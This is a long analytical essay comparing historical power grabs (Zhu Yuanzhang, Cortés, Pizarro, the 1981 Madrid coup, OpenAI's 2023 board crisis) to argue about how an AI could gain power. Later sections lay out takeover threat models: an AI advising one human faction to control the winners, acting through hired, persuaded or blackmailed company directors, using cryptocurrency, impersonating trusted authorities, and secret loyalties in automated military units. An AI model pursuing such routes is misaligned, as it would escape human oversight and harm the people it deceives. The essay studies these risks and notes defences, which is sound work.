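To estimate the chance that someone like Zhu succeeds, we need to know how many people like him tried, which depends on where we start counting. Suppose that the disasters of the 1340s orphaned 100,000 boys, that 2,000 of them later led rebels of some kind, and that by 1360 there were six serious contenders for China. Knowing nothing about Zhu's abilities, we would then put his chance at one in 100,000 when he was orphaned, one in 2,000 when he was a minor rebel leader, and one in six when he ruled Nanjing. Historians can come close to counting only the serious contenders, since most of the failed rebels died before anyone wrote about them.

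A trait that both winners share may not have helped them win, as with recklessness among the officers who attempted coups. If half of all rebel leaders have some useless trait, there is a one in four chance that both winners have it. Among ten such traits, we should expect the two men to share two or three.

*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* argues that probably no individual has made a sudden, enormous jump in power. A single counterexample would refute this, but Zhu's enormous rise is not one, because it was not sudden. If the chronicles are roughly right, his army grew from 700 recruits in 1353 to 200,000 soldiers in 1363. That is about eight doublings, or one every 15 months, which fits the essay's other claim that power usually grows in proportion to the power a person already has.

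## Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque: small forces against large states

Zhu Yuanzhang took 16 years to rise from rebel recruit to emperor, in a country whose language and politics he knew. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 Spaniards who knew almost nothing about the Aztec Empire, and captured its capital 28 months later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, took the Inca emperor prisoner. Between 1507 and 1515 Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with fewer than 2,000 Portuguese, seized ports that controlled much of the trade of the Indian Ocean. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that an AI could gain power in a similar way.

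### Mexico

Cortés had permission from the governor of Cuba to explore and trade, but not to conquer, and the governor had tried to recall him before he sailed. On the Mexican coast he ordered his men to found a town, whose council declared that he answered directly to the king of Spain. Then he disabled his ships so that nobody could go home.

The Aztecs collected tribute from conquered towns but mostly left the local rulers in place, and many of those rulers resented Aztec control. Some joined Cortés as he marched inland. Tlaxcala, an independent state that had fought the Aztecs for decades, attacked him several times before it allied with him. In November 1519 the emperor, Moctezuma, let the Spaniards into Tenochtitlan, an island city of perhaps 200,000 people. Within about a week Cortés had taken Moctezuma hostage and begun giving orders through him.

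The next spring, about 900 Spaniards under Pánfilo de Narváez landed to arrest Cortés. Cortés surprised them with fewer than 300 of his own men, lost two men, and recruited most of the survivors. While he was away, his deputy massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rebelled. Moctezuma died in the fighting. When the Spaniards fled on the night of 30 June 1520, they lost between 800 and 1,200 men, along with several thousand Tlaxcalans.

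The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala. The Aztecs offered Tlaxcala an alliance against the Spaniards, and some of its leaders wanted to accept. Maxixcatl, who ruled one of its four main towns, persuaded the others to stay allied with Cortés. Over the following months Cortés conquered or won over the towns around Tenochtitlan, while Tlaxcalan porters carried the parts of 13 small warships over the mountains to the lake. The siege began in May 1521. A month later the defenders captured dozens of Spaniards and nearly caught Cortés, and many of his allies left for a time, but the city fell on 13 August.

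### Peru and the Indian Ocean

As Kokotajlo tells it, Pizarro reached Peru as a civil war between two brothers was ending. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet him because Pizarro said he came in peace. Pizarro's men ambushed the emperor's escort and captured him, and his army held back, probably fearing that the Spanish would kill him. Pizarro gave orders through his prisoner for months, then killed him and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of some Inca generals. Manco Inca, whom Pizarro installed as a puppet emperor, later escaped and led a rebellion. He destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. Inca resistance lasted until 1572.

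Albuquerque served the king of Portugal, who wanted to control the spice trade by holding a few well-placed ports. He forced Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, to submit in 1507, but could not hold it after several of his captains deserted. In 1510 a local privateer, Timoji, encouraged him to attack Goa in India. He took it, lost it within months and took it again. He captured Malacca in 1511. In 1513 he failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, and he secured Hormuz only in 1515, so Kokotajlo is wrong to write that he had completed the Portuguese plan by 1513.

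| | Cortés | Pizarro | Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europeans at the start | About 500 | 168 | 460 at Hormuz |
| Europeans in a later attack | About 1,000 at Tenochtitlan | – | About 1,500 at Malacca |
| Allies | 50,000–200,000 at Tenochtitlan | Inca factions, numbers uncertain | About 2,000 at Goa, 800 at Malacca |
| Time | 28 months to the fall of the capital | About a year from the ambush to the capture of Cuzco | Eight years from the first attack on Hormuz to its final capture |

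### What Kokotajlo infers from them

In his June 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argued against a simple model of conflict. In this model, an AI starts out in a laboratory with little money and no army. To take over, it would need intelligence or technology so superior that it was stronger than the rest of the world combined. He later summed up one version of this view as the argument that China is far more capable than any individual person but can't take over the world, so an AI would have to be vastly more capable than the most powerful human to do so.

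The conquistadors were never stronger than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo thinks conquest works mainly by convincing people to obey. A conqueror can beat one rival at a time and gain allies with each victory, as Temüjin did. People also tend to follow whoever they expect others to follow, so it helps to look like the obvious leader.

A reader of the talk compared this process to an epidemic, and Kokotajlo agreed. Suppose a force of 500 grows by half after each campaign because new allies join it. After 13 campaigns it has about 97,000 fighters. If it shrinks by a tenth each time, only about 130 are left. So an enormous conquest doesn't imply an enormous advantage. But a single disaster can end the process early. If the force has a 90% chance of surviving each campaign, its chance of surviving all 13 is only about 25%.

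Kokotajlo credits the conquerors' success to better but not vastly better technology, and to "strategic and diplomatic cunning". He doubts that 500 local warriors with Spanish equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He also doubts that all three men were geniuses, because so much talent would be unlikely to appear in one small region at one time. He guesses that the cunning came from experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for about a century.

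An AI would have no experience of conquest, but he suggests that greater intelligence might give it the same benefits. It also would not need an army of robots, because it could advise one group of humans in a conflict with another and end up in control of the winners.

His example of the 500 warriors is of limited help because they would have lacked ships to bring more horses and a distant king to speak for, as well as Spanish experience. They would probably also have had old enemies among the towns they needed as allies.

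### Smallpox

Many of Kokotajlo's readers objected that disease had defeated the Aztecs and Incas. Europeans had some immunity to smallpox, while nobody in the Americas had been exposed to it before. One critic, Matthew Barnett, argued that a society loses far more than 90% of its strength when 90% of its people die, because its chain of command collapses too.

Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had held Moctezuma captive for months, so it can't explain how Cortés allied with Tlaxcala or first entered the capital. It did help him in the siege, though it killed people on both sides, including Moctezuma's successor, who had ruled for less than three months, and Maxixcatl and many other Tlaxcalans. If an epidemic kills a third of each side, 75,000 allies against 100,000 defenders become 50,000 against about 67,000, and the ratio stays the same. But the Spaniards mostly survived,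 so they then made up a larger share of the army. Some allied towns also asked Cortés to settle who should succeed their dead rulers, which added to his authority.

In Peru, an epidemic (probably smallpox) killed the emperor and his chosen heir several years before Pizarro's ambush, and the civil war was fought over the succession. Pizarro would have faced a much more united empire without the epidemic.

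Kokotajlo at first accepted part of the objection and added that such conquests were possible "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He withdrew this caveat after reading three long histories. He argues that even if disease had cut an empire's strength by 90%, invaders facing odds of 10,000 to one would still have faced odds of 1,000 to one. He also argues that civil wars are common without epidemics, and points out that plague played no part in Albuquerque's success.

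Cortés and Pizarro conquered empires, but Albuquerque did not. He took Malacca, which was a state in its own right, and Goa, a port that the Sultanate of Bijapur could lose and survive. Smallpox seems to have contributed to the disruption in Peru, but ordinary politics had already divided Mexico before the disease arrived there.

### The allies' own war

The Spaniards were at most about 2% of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan. An article from Oxford University Press (2021) calls the story that 500 Spaniards toppled the empire a "blatant falsehood". It draws on *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* by the historian Matthew Restall, who argues that Spanish accounts left out the tens of thousands of native people who fought, guided and translated.

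In 1560 the rulers of Huejotzingo, a city near Tlaxcala, told the Spanish king that their men had marched with the Spaniards to conquer places as far away as Guatemala (quoted by Restall in a passage reproduced in Far Outliers' *New World Allies of the Conquistadors*, 2012). Towns that wrote to the king usually wanted something from him, so they had a reason to exaggerate their loyalty, but other evidence also shows that native soldiers greatly outnumbered the Spaniards. Publishers Weekly's review of Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* describes the conquest as "in many respects a civil war between natives".

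On this account, the Tlaxcalans already wanted to destroy Tenochtitlan, and Cortés was useful to them in a war they were already fighting. He did not trick them into serving him. In July 1520 they could have killed every Spaniard in their territory. Tlaxcala's rulers chose to spare them, though Cortés had given them reasons to do so.

Kokotajlo accepts that the allies did most of the fighting, and his model depends on it. But this doesn't explain why the Spaniards ended up in charge of their allies. One reason may be that each town feared domination by its neighbours more than by a few hundred foreigners. Tlaxcala did receive better treatment than other towns after the conquest, and for decades the Spanish governed mostly through local nobles and existing tribute systems. But repeated epidemics killed most of the native population during the sixteenth century, while more Spaniards kept arriving.

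A commenter on *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, a later post by Kokotajlo, argued that it was misleading to say Cortés and Pizarro had conquered these regions, since most people there lived outside Spanish control for a long time. Kokotajlo replied that what matters is how long people have a realistic chance of driving the invaders out. If that chance is gone after ten years, they have in effect lost, even if the worst consequences take a century to arrive.

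### Horses, ships and reinforcements

After more reading, Kokotajlo ranked horses as the most important Spanish technology, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns. He thought the small warships on the lake might have been necessary for victory. In his talk, he also conceded that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, and that they were nearly annihilated several times. Some military historians think he underestimates the Spaniards' military advantage, because their horses, steel and disciplined formations came from many centuries of Old World warfare. In the Indian Ocean, the Portuguese advantage was mostly at sea. Malacca's defenders had plenty of guns, but few local ships could fight a Portuguese warship.

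Kokotajlo says that the conquerors succeeded more or less without support from home. This is hard to reconcile with the losses in Mexico. Cortés probably lost more Spaniards in one night in 1520 than he had landed with, yet he had about 1,000 for the siege. His reinforcements came from Narváez's army and from ships that kept arriving with men, horses and gunpowder. Nobody in Spain had planned most of this, but Cortés could replace his losses because Spain already had colonies in the Caribbean, whereas 500 Aztecs landing in Spain would have had no such ships following them.

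Albuquerque governed Portuguese India on the king's behalf, not as an independent adventurer, and fleets from Lisbon reached it every year. Pizarro had a royal contract that named him governor of Peru before he had conquered any of it.

### The expeditions that failed

When Kokotajlo was asked in the talk about conquistadors who failed, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He said there were no other empires like those of the Aztecs and Incas for them to fail against. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that he picked only the successes. But two victories could still be luck, and Pizarro had the advantage of copying Cortés.

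The failures also help show what the successes depended on. Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched about 300 men inland. Four members of the expedition reached Mexico eight years later. Narváez's record against Cortés suggests he was a poor commander, so he may have failed for lack of skill.

Hernando de Soto's failure is harder to explain that way. He had been one of Pizarro's captains at the capture of Atahualpa and had become rich from the ransom. In 1539 he landed in Florida with about 600 men and more than 200 horses, a much larger force than Pizarro's. He used the same method, seizing a chief and making the chief's people supply food and porters. But the region had many small chiefdoms and no emperor, so each captive gave him control of only one territory. In 1540 the chief Tascalusa, whom he was holding, led him into an ambush at the town of Mabila.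 The Spaniards killed many people there but lost much of their equipment. De Soto died of fever in 1542, and about half of his men reached Mexico.

Capturing the ruler worked best where people were used to obeying one. De Soto had experience, horses, steel and few scruples, but he found no empire to take over. The Spanish had similar trouble with the Maya of Yucatán, who lived in many separate states. The Spanish first invaded in 1527, and the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697.

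### How much of the precedent survives

The conquests do refute the simple model, because a group weaker than its opponents can still defeat them by recruiting some of them to fight the others. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, a later essay on LessWrong, adds that Cortés attacked early partly because he feared that another Spaniard would conquer the Aztecs first. He could easily have lost. The essay suggests that rival AIs might also act before they are sure of winning, and that the first ones might need human collaborators and might fail.

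There is much less evidence that the conquerors won because they were cleverer. Kokotajlo tested this idea informally in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, writing down predictions before he read a 1,400-page nineteenth-century history of the two conquests. He gave a 65% chance that he would find the Aztecs at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning, and afterwards marked the answer "Unclear". He concluded that the Aztecs had understood Spanish weapons and tactics less well than the Spaniards understood theirs, and that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without smallpox. These results are weak evidence, because he judged them himself, mostly from one old book that relied heavily on Spanish accounts. But the result on diplomatic cunning, which matters most here, did not support his own theory.

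The evidence for a difference in information is better. According to Kokotajlo's notes, Pizarro interviewed Cortés before he set out, while the Incas did not know what had happened to the Aztecs. Atahualpa walked into the ambush with an unarmed escort. He had just won a civil war and was presumably capable, but he had never heard of Spaniards kidnapping an emperor. A less intelligent ruler who knew about Moctezuma might have stayed under his army's protection.

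The three conquerors also kept little of the power they won. Cortés lost the government of Mexico within five years of the siege, Albuquerque died in 1515 after the king of Portugal had replaced him, and Spanish rivals murdered Pizarro in 1541. Pizarro's brother Gonzalo later led Peru's settlers in a revolt against the crown and took control of the country. In 1546 the king sent a priest, Pedro de la Gasca, to deal with him. La Gasca arrived without an army, but he could grant royal pardons, and the commanders of Gonzalo's fleet soon changed sides. By 1548 La Gasca had an army, and when it met Gonzalo's near Cuzco, most of Gonzalo's soldiers deserted to him with hardly a fight.

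## Madrid 1981 and OpenAI 2023: who gets obeyed

Pedro de la Gasca could win Peru back without bringing an army because Gonzalo Pizarro's soldiers accepted that the king of Spain decided who governed it. Two modern disputes also depended on whom people would obey. In Madrid in 1981, officers held the whole parliament at gunpoint, but the king used the telephone to defeat them. At OpenAI in 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, as it had the legal right to do, but had to take him back. Each dispute ended within five days, which was too little time for anyone to become cleverer or much richer.

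### Eighteen hours in Madrid

The dictator Francisco Franco died in 1975, and his chosen successor, King Juan Carlos, helped turn Spain into a democracy, which many officers disliked. On 23 February 1981, while parliament was voting on a new prime minister, Lieutenant-Colonel Antonio Tejero led armed men of the Civil Guard, a militarised police force, into the chamber. They took the government and all 350 deputies hostage. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch put tanks on the streets. A third plotter, General Alfonso Armada, who had once run the king's household, hoped to step in as a rescuer and become prime minister.

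The plotters told other officers that the king was on their side. *The 1981 coup d'état and trial in Spain* (Powell, 2019) describes how Armada, who often spoke to Juan Carlos, gave Milans this impression, and how Tejero shouted "in the name of the King" as he burst into parliament. The army's best-equipped unit, the Brunete Armoured Division, was preparing to advance on Madrid, but its commander had doubts and telephoned the palace to ask for Armada. He was told that Armada was not there and was not expected, and the division stood down.

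The king spent the evening telephoning the captains-general, who commanded the army's regions. According to Powell, they always offered to obey him once he made clear that he opposed the coup. The commander in Madrid, Guillermo Quintana Lacaci, later said that he would have stormed parliament if the king had ordered it. After midnight Armada went to parliament and offered Tejero a flight abroad. Tejero, who had not risked his life for a coalition government that included Communists, threw him out. The king condemned the coup on television at 1:15 am, and the hostages were free by about midday.

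In February 2026 Spain released 153 secret documents about the coup, roughly a quarter of those located so far (Artiles Garcia and Iniguez De Onzono, *Spain releases secret 1981 coup documents after 45 years*, 2026). They include no transcript of the king's calls. The king wrote in his memoirs that half of the captains-general favoured the coup but would not defy him. Ara's *The documents from February 23rd support the official version of the coup* (2026) notes that the files can't confirm this, and infoLibre's *Los nuevos documentos del 23-F alargan la sombra* reports that they also don't settle what he said to Armada in the months before the coup.

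The files suggest how much the king's supposed approval mattered. One captain said he would not have taken part without it, though he had fled abroad and had reason to excuse himself. Anonymous notes by later plotters list leaving the king free as the first mistake of the 1981 coup attempt, and one of their plans made his palace a target.

### Why each officer watched the others

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* contrasts this with seeing a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as an election, which the more popular side wins.

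Suppose an officer expects the following consequences for himself, on an arbitrary scale.

| Officer's choice | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 10 (promotion) | −30 (prison) |
| Stay loyal | −10 (dismissal) | 0 (no change) |

If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, joining is worth 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) and staying loyal is worth −10*p*. Joining is better only if *p* is above 0.6.

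An officer's opinion of democracy doesn't affect this calculation, assuming that his own choice is too small to decide the result and that he has no scruples about breaking his oath. If he would welcome military rule, he gains from a successful coup whether or not he joined it, so the gain adds equally to both rows and cancels out. The coup will succeed if enough officers join, so *p* is his guess about whether enough others will, and they are all making the same kind of guess.

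An officer who believed the plotters at seven that evening might have put *p* at 0.8. A call from the king could have reduced it to 0.2, because the king was presumably telling the other commanders the same thing, and the officer expected them to listen. If an unknown colonel had called and been just as firm, the officer would have learned only what one colonel thought. A broadcast can work better than private calls, since everyone who hears it knows that others have heard it. This is why plotters so often seize the radio station. Australian Outlook describes their aim as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has changed sides, which Singh calls "making a fact".

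Singh's theory fits the failed Soviet coup of August 1991, which the top officers supported. It also helps explain why coups rarely involve much killing, since few officers will sacrifice their men for a side they expect to lose. But The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that plotters in Turkey captured the national broadcaster in 2016 and still failed. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, reached the public through a video call that a television presenter held up to the camera. The review also suggests that coordination may depend on legitimacy, because a message may convince officers only if they already doubt the government's right to rule.

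In an earlier Spanish coup, in July 1936, nobody settled the officers' expectations. Only four of the 18 divisional generals rebelled, but just over half of all officers supported the rising, according to Powell. The two sides then fought for nearly three years.

### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023, a non-profit board had legal control of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. One of the four, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he considered Altman's dishonesty, and his document ran to 52 pages, according to CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, but the board published none of it.

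Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned in protest. By Monday Microsoft, the largest investor, had offered to hire him and Altman, and OpenAI's employees were signing a letter that told the board to resign and reinstate them. The employees wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to every one of them who wanted it, according to the text quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported about 500 signatures at the outset and more than 700 by the afternoon. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the total at 747 out of 770 by the end of the day. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. He had to accept an outside investigation and a new board that did not include him, but only one of the directors who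 had dismissed him remained on it.

The employees faced a similar choice to the officers. Twenty people leaving would have given up good jobs for nothing, because OpenAI would have survived without them. But if 700 had left, the rest would have worked for a company that could hardly operate, and their shares would have lost most of their value just as investors were preparing to buy some at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Microsoft's offer made leaving less risky, and the signatories wrote only that they "may choose to resign". As the number of signatures rose, each employee could see what the others were likely to do.

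A signature was therefore weak evidence of loyalty to Altman. Mira Murati, who briefly replaced him, testified that he had at times deceived her, but that she wanted him to stay because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Sutskever also signed the letter, and testified that the company would otherwise have been destroyed (Observer, *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case*, 2026). Both testified more than two years later, after founding their own companies.

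Sutskever is one of the most accomplished AI researchers, and he had prepared his case carefully. But he avoided the internet for most of that weekend and did not know at first that Microsoft had offered to hire the staff. Altman's skill at building relationships probably helped him, because he had powerful allies who acted quickly. Without Microsoft's offer, though, the employees might have been much less willing to threaten to leave.

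### Tradition, charisma and law

In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber gave three grounds on which people accept that someone has the right to command them:

- **Tradition:** people obey a king or chief because their ancestors did.
- **Charisma:** followers believe that a prophet, war hero or party leader has extraordinary personal gifts.
- **Law:** people obey whoever holds an office under valid rules, whatever that person is like.

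Juan Carlos could appeal to both tradition and law. The constitution gave him supreme command of the armed forces, though it also gave control of defence to the government, whose members Tejero was holding hostage. Quintana Lacaci also said he obeyed the king because Franco had told him to. These reasons reinforced each other, so even officers who disagreed about democracy could agree to obey the king.

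OpenAI's board had only legal authority. It could choose the chief executive, but it couldn't stop anyone from resigning, whereas a Spanish officer who disobeyed in 1981 could go to prison. Altman had some charisma, but the employees also had jobs and money to protect. Weber distinguished obeying out of fear or self-interest from obeying because one believes the ruler has a right to command.

### What an AI would lack

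Grace argues that AI systems would start with few of these advantages. A person's power depends heavily on whether other people employ, elect, pay or listen to them, and humans could decide not to give AI systems such openings. She imagines capable AI systems that own nothing, cannot vote and get no pay. Their owners would keep the income from their work, so the systems would not get rich by working the way a clever immigrant might. The essay that compares a powerful person to a key calls this kind of power "keyholder" power. A bank ignores a stranger's signature however clever the stranger is, and an AI without keyholder power would be in the same position.

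The law mostly supports Grace's argument. AI systems can't own property or make contracts for themselves in any major legal system, and in 2024 Utah barred its courts and agencies from recognising an AI as a legal person. That year a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a man whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

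Accountability is one reason people trust others with power. A treasurer who steals can go to prison, and a surgeon can lose her licence. An AI's owner can switch it off or retrain it, but nobody knows whether that prospect would deter it. Grace adds that people don't understand AI systems well enough to predict what they will do, so even a well-behaved one is a risky employee. Suppose a human's work is worth 90 and an AI's is worth 100, but the AI has a 5% chance of doing damage costing 300. The AI's expected value is 100 − (0.05 × 300) = 85, so the employer should choose the human.

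Surveys show that many people are wary of AI. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems. The figure was 39% in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones. In the United States, *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, found that 31% of adults trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, while 60% did not. Among people who used AI, 46% trusted it to do so. But *European Tech Insights* (2021), a survey by IE University in Spain, found that 51% of Europeans favoured giving some seats in parliament to an algorithm, though some of them may have been expressing their dislike of politicians.

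### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet and gradually take over decisions on public contracts. He said this would end corruption. Diella had begun that year as an assistant on the government's website. A state agency had developed it with Microsoft, using OpenAI's models.

Albanian law requires ministers to be adult citizens, so the president's decree gave Rama responsibility for setting up and running the "virtual minister". The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. In October Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 assistants, one for each member of parliament from his party. In December prosecutors put the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging public contracts. In early 2026 the actress who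 had lent Diella her face and voice went to court to stop the government from using them.

Diella had an official title, but Rama had the legal authority and the agency's staff controlled the software. If the staff were corrupt, Diella could not guarantee honest contracts.

### Acting through people

An AI with no rights could use a person who has them, as Cortés used Moctezuma. It could hire, persuade or blackmail a company director, who could then sign contracts and open bank accounts. The director would not have to know that the instructions came from an AI. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law may allow software to run a company with no human members, though other lawyers doubt it. An AI would not need a person to spend cryptocurrency, because anyone who has a wallet's secret key can spend the money in it.

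A person acting as a front for an AI can also turn against it, as Manco Inca turned against Pizarro. A company director in that role could go to the police, and he would have the legal power to undo much of what he had signed.

An AI could also imitate someone people already obey. In early 2024 criminals used faked video of senior managers to persuade an employee of the engineering firm Arup to transfer about $25 million. The plotters in Madrid did something similar without technology when they claimed to have the king's support. Their bluff failed when a general telephoned the palace. Organisations can protect themselves in the same way, by checking important orders through a separate channel.

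### Authority in return for useful work

Grace acknowledges that people might also give an AI authority willingly, because its usefulness could outweigh their distrust. If the AI's work in the earlier example were worth 150 instead of 100, its expected value would be 135, and the employer should choose it over the human despite the risk. She also thinks AI systems could win support by claiming to be an oppressed minority.

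Power might pass to an AI without any change in the law. In 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he used AI tools for second opinions. He still made the decisions, but a leader who always followed an AI's advice would keep only formal authority. Stalin's colleagues made him general secretary to handle administrative work, and most of them did not expect the post to give him power over them.

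An adviser's power lasts only while people keep taking the advice, so a government could protect itself by keeping other ways to get the work done. This becomes harder as staff lose the skills to do it themselves. Competition also pushes companies and armies to rely on AI, because those that refuse may lose to rivals that accept the risk.

### Replacing the people who could refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and that advanced AI could remove this need by doing their work. They worry mainly that a small group could use AI to seize power, and they describe three dangers. Leaders could deploy AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that an army or government later adopts. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that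 is very good at weapons design, strategy or hacking.

Suppose a general needs 600 of the 1,000 military units in a capital to seize power. If humans command them all, 401 refusals are enough to stop him. If AI systems that always obey him run 500 of the units, he needs only 100 of the other 500, so 401 of those 500 would have to refuse. With 600 automated units, he needs no human support at all. The Brunete division's commander could not have stopped such a coup by telephone. At OpenAI, the employees' threat to resign would have been far weaker if AI systems could have done their work.

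The same reasoning applies to a misaligned AI that secretly controlled the machines, since it would not need anyone to accept its right to rule. But armies and companies would first have to automate enough of their work without noticing that the systems would obey the AI instead of them. People would also have to keep supplying and repairing the machines until AI could do that too.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to make AI systems that refuse to assist coups, and they want independent experts to check those systems for secret loyalties. Quintana Lacaci would not have met the first requirement, since he said he would have stormed parliament if the king had told him to.

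## What the cases share and where they differ

King Juan Carlos used his title and a telephone to defeat a coup overnight, while Zhu Yuanzhang fought for 16 years to become emperor. The table shows how much each factor mattered for them and twelve other men. "Decisive" means that the man would probably have failed without the factor, and "helpful" means that it improved his chances. "Absent" means that he lacked it or that it played no visible part, and "unknown" means that the evidence is too thin to judge. Position includes offices he won while rising to power, and disorder includes civil war and deep political division.

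| Case | General intelligence | Social skill | Ruthlessness | Starting resources | Position or office | Disorder | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Decisive | Absent | Absent | Decisive |
| Madoff | Unknown | Decisive | Decisive | Helpful | Decisive | Absent | Helpful |
| Escobar | Unknown | Helpful | Decisive | Absent | Absent | Helpful | Helpful |
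| Jones | Unknown | Decisive | Helpful | Absent | Helpful | Absent | Unknown |
| Asahara | Unknown | Decisive | Helpful | Absent | Absent | Absent | Helpful |
| Hitler | Unknown | Decisive | Decisive | Absent | Decisive | Decisive | Decisive |
| Stalin | Helpful | Decisive | Helpful | Absent | Decisive | Decisive | Decisive |
| Genghis Khan | Unknown | Decisive | Helpful | Absent | Helpful | Decisive | Helpful |
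| Zhu Yuanzhang | Unknown | Decisive | Helpful | Absent | Helpful | Decisive | Decisive |
| Cortés | Unknown | Decisive | Decisive | Decisive | Helpful | Decisive | Decisive |
| Pizarro | Unknown | Helpful | Decisive | Decisive | Helpful | Decisive | Helpful |
| Albuquerque | Unknown | Helpful | Helpful | Decisive | Decisive | Unknown | Unknown |
| Juan Carlos, 1981 | Unknown | Helpful | Absent | Absent | Decisive | Absent | Decisive |
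| Altman, 2023 | Unknown | Helpful | Unknown | Decisive | Absent | Absent | Helpful |

Most of these men get "unknown" for general intelligence, even though many were obviously good at what they did. Cunning in dealing with people counts here as social skill, and inferring a man's intelligence from his victories would make the argument circular. Stalin and Gates get "helpful" because they did well at school long before they had power.

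Stalin's ruthlessness counts as only "helpful" because Trotsky had ordered executions too, and the great purges came after Stalin had beaten his main rivals. Hitler's counts as "decisive" because he used arrests and murder to turn a limited office into a dictatorship. He was also lucky to get that office while his party was in decline.

Juan Carlos owed a lot to the plotters' mistake of leaving him free to make phone calls. Altman had just lost his position, so his mark for resources refers to his backers, above all Microsoft. Former colleagues have accused him of dishonesty, but it isn't clear that any dishonesty had anything to do with his return.

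### Gains through other people

Nearly all of these men made their largest gains by getting other people to act for them. Tlaxcalans fought for Cortés, and feeder funds found clients for Madoff. Boix and Svolik (2009) start their theory of dictatorship from the observation that most dictators lack the resources to govern alone, so they look for powerful supporters and agree to share power with them. People may cooperate out of fear, like Escobar's judges, or without knowing what they are helping with, like Madoff's clients.

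Pizarro's capture of Atahualpa is almost an exception, since his 168 men had hardly any local help that day. But the capture was useful only because the emperor's subjects kept obeying him. Musk's refusal to switch on Starlink near Crimea is a better exception, because he owned the system and only had to leave it as it was.

Most of the men also used early gains to win later ones. Temüjin took defeated warriors into his army, and each program written for Gates's system attracted more buyers. In *On the dynamics of social hierarchy*, Redhead, Cheng and colleagues measured a mild form of this among 263 students at a North American university. The students worked for 16 weeks in 66 randomly assigned groups, on a project worth 30% of their grade, and rated each other four times. The study distinguished prestige, which is respect for someone's skill and helpfulness, from dominance, which works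 through fear. Prestige raised a student's later rank, and higher rank raised later prestige even more. Someone who gets ahead early may therefore come to seem more able, which is another reason to distrust what people write about winners.

Early gains did not always help. Every deposit added to what Madoff owed, and Escobar's murders united his enemies. Jones got complete obedience from his followers by making demands that drove other people away.

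### Winning power and keeping it

The ability that first gave a man a chance at power was often different from the one that let him keep it. Hitler attracted party members with speeches, got the chancellorship through private negotiations and then relied on the police. Gates began as a programmer, but his fortune depended on a licence. Cortés and Pizarro were much better at conquering than at keeping what they conquered. Genghis Khan is an exception, because he rewarded loyal followers both before and after he became ruler. Madoff is another, because seeming trustworthy both brought in clients and calmed the ones who had doubts.

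Ordinary managers change as well. *Longitudinal Bidirectional Associations between Personality and Becoming a Leader* (Asselmann, Holst and Specht, 2022) used a long-running German survey to compare 2,683 people in leadership positions with 33,663 others. Years before their promotion, the future leaders were more extraverted, more conscientious and more willing to take risks than the others. As the promotion approached, they became still more extraverted and willing to take risks. Afterwards they became less extraverted, less willing to take risks and less conscientious. The new job may have required them to behave differently, or they may have stopped trying to impress people.

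### Do ruthless people rise at work?

Ruthlessness was at least helpful to 12 of the 14 men, but nearly all of them are famous because they succeeded, so these cases may make it look more essential than it is. A fairer test is to measure people's personalities before they have any power and then see what happens to them.

Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities*, studied people who had filled in personality questionnaires for their courses at American universities. In 2018, about 14 years later on average, the researchers asked them how much power they had at work. Psychologists call people disagreeable if they tend to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish. In the first study, 457 people reported their influence over decisions, control over subordinates and rank. The second study surveyed 214 people and 540 of their co-workers.

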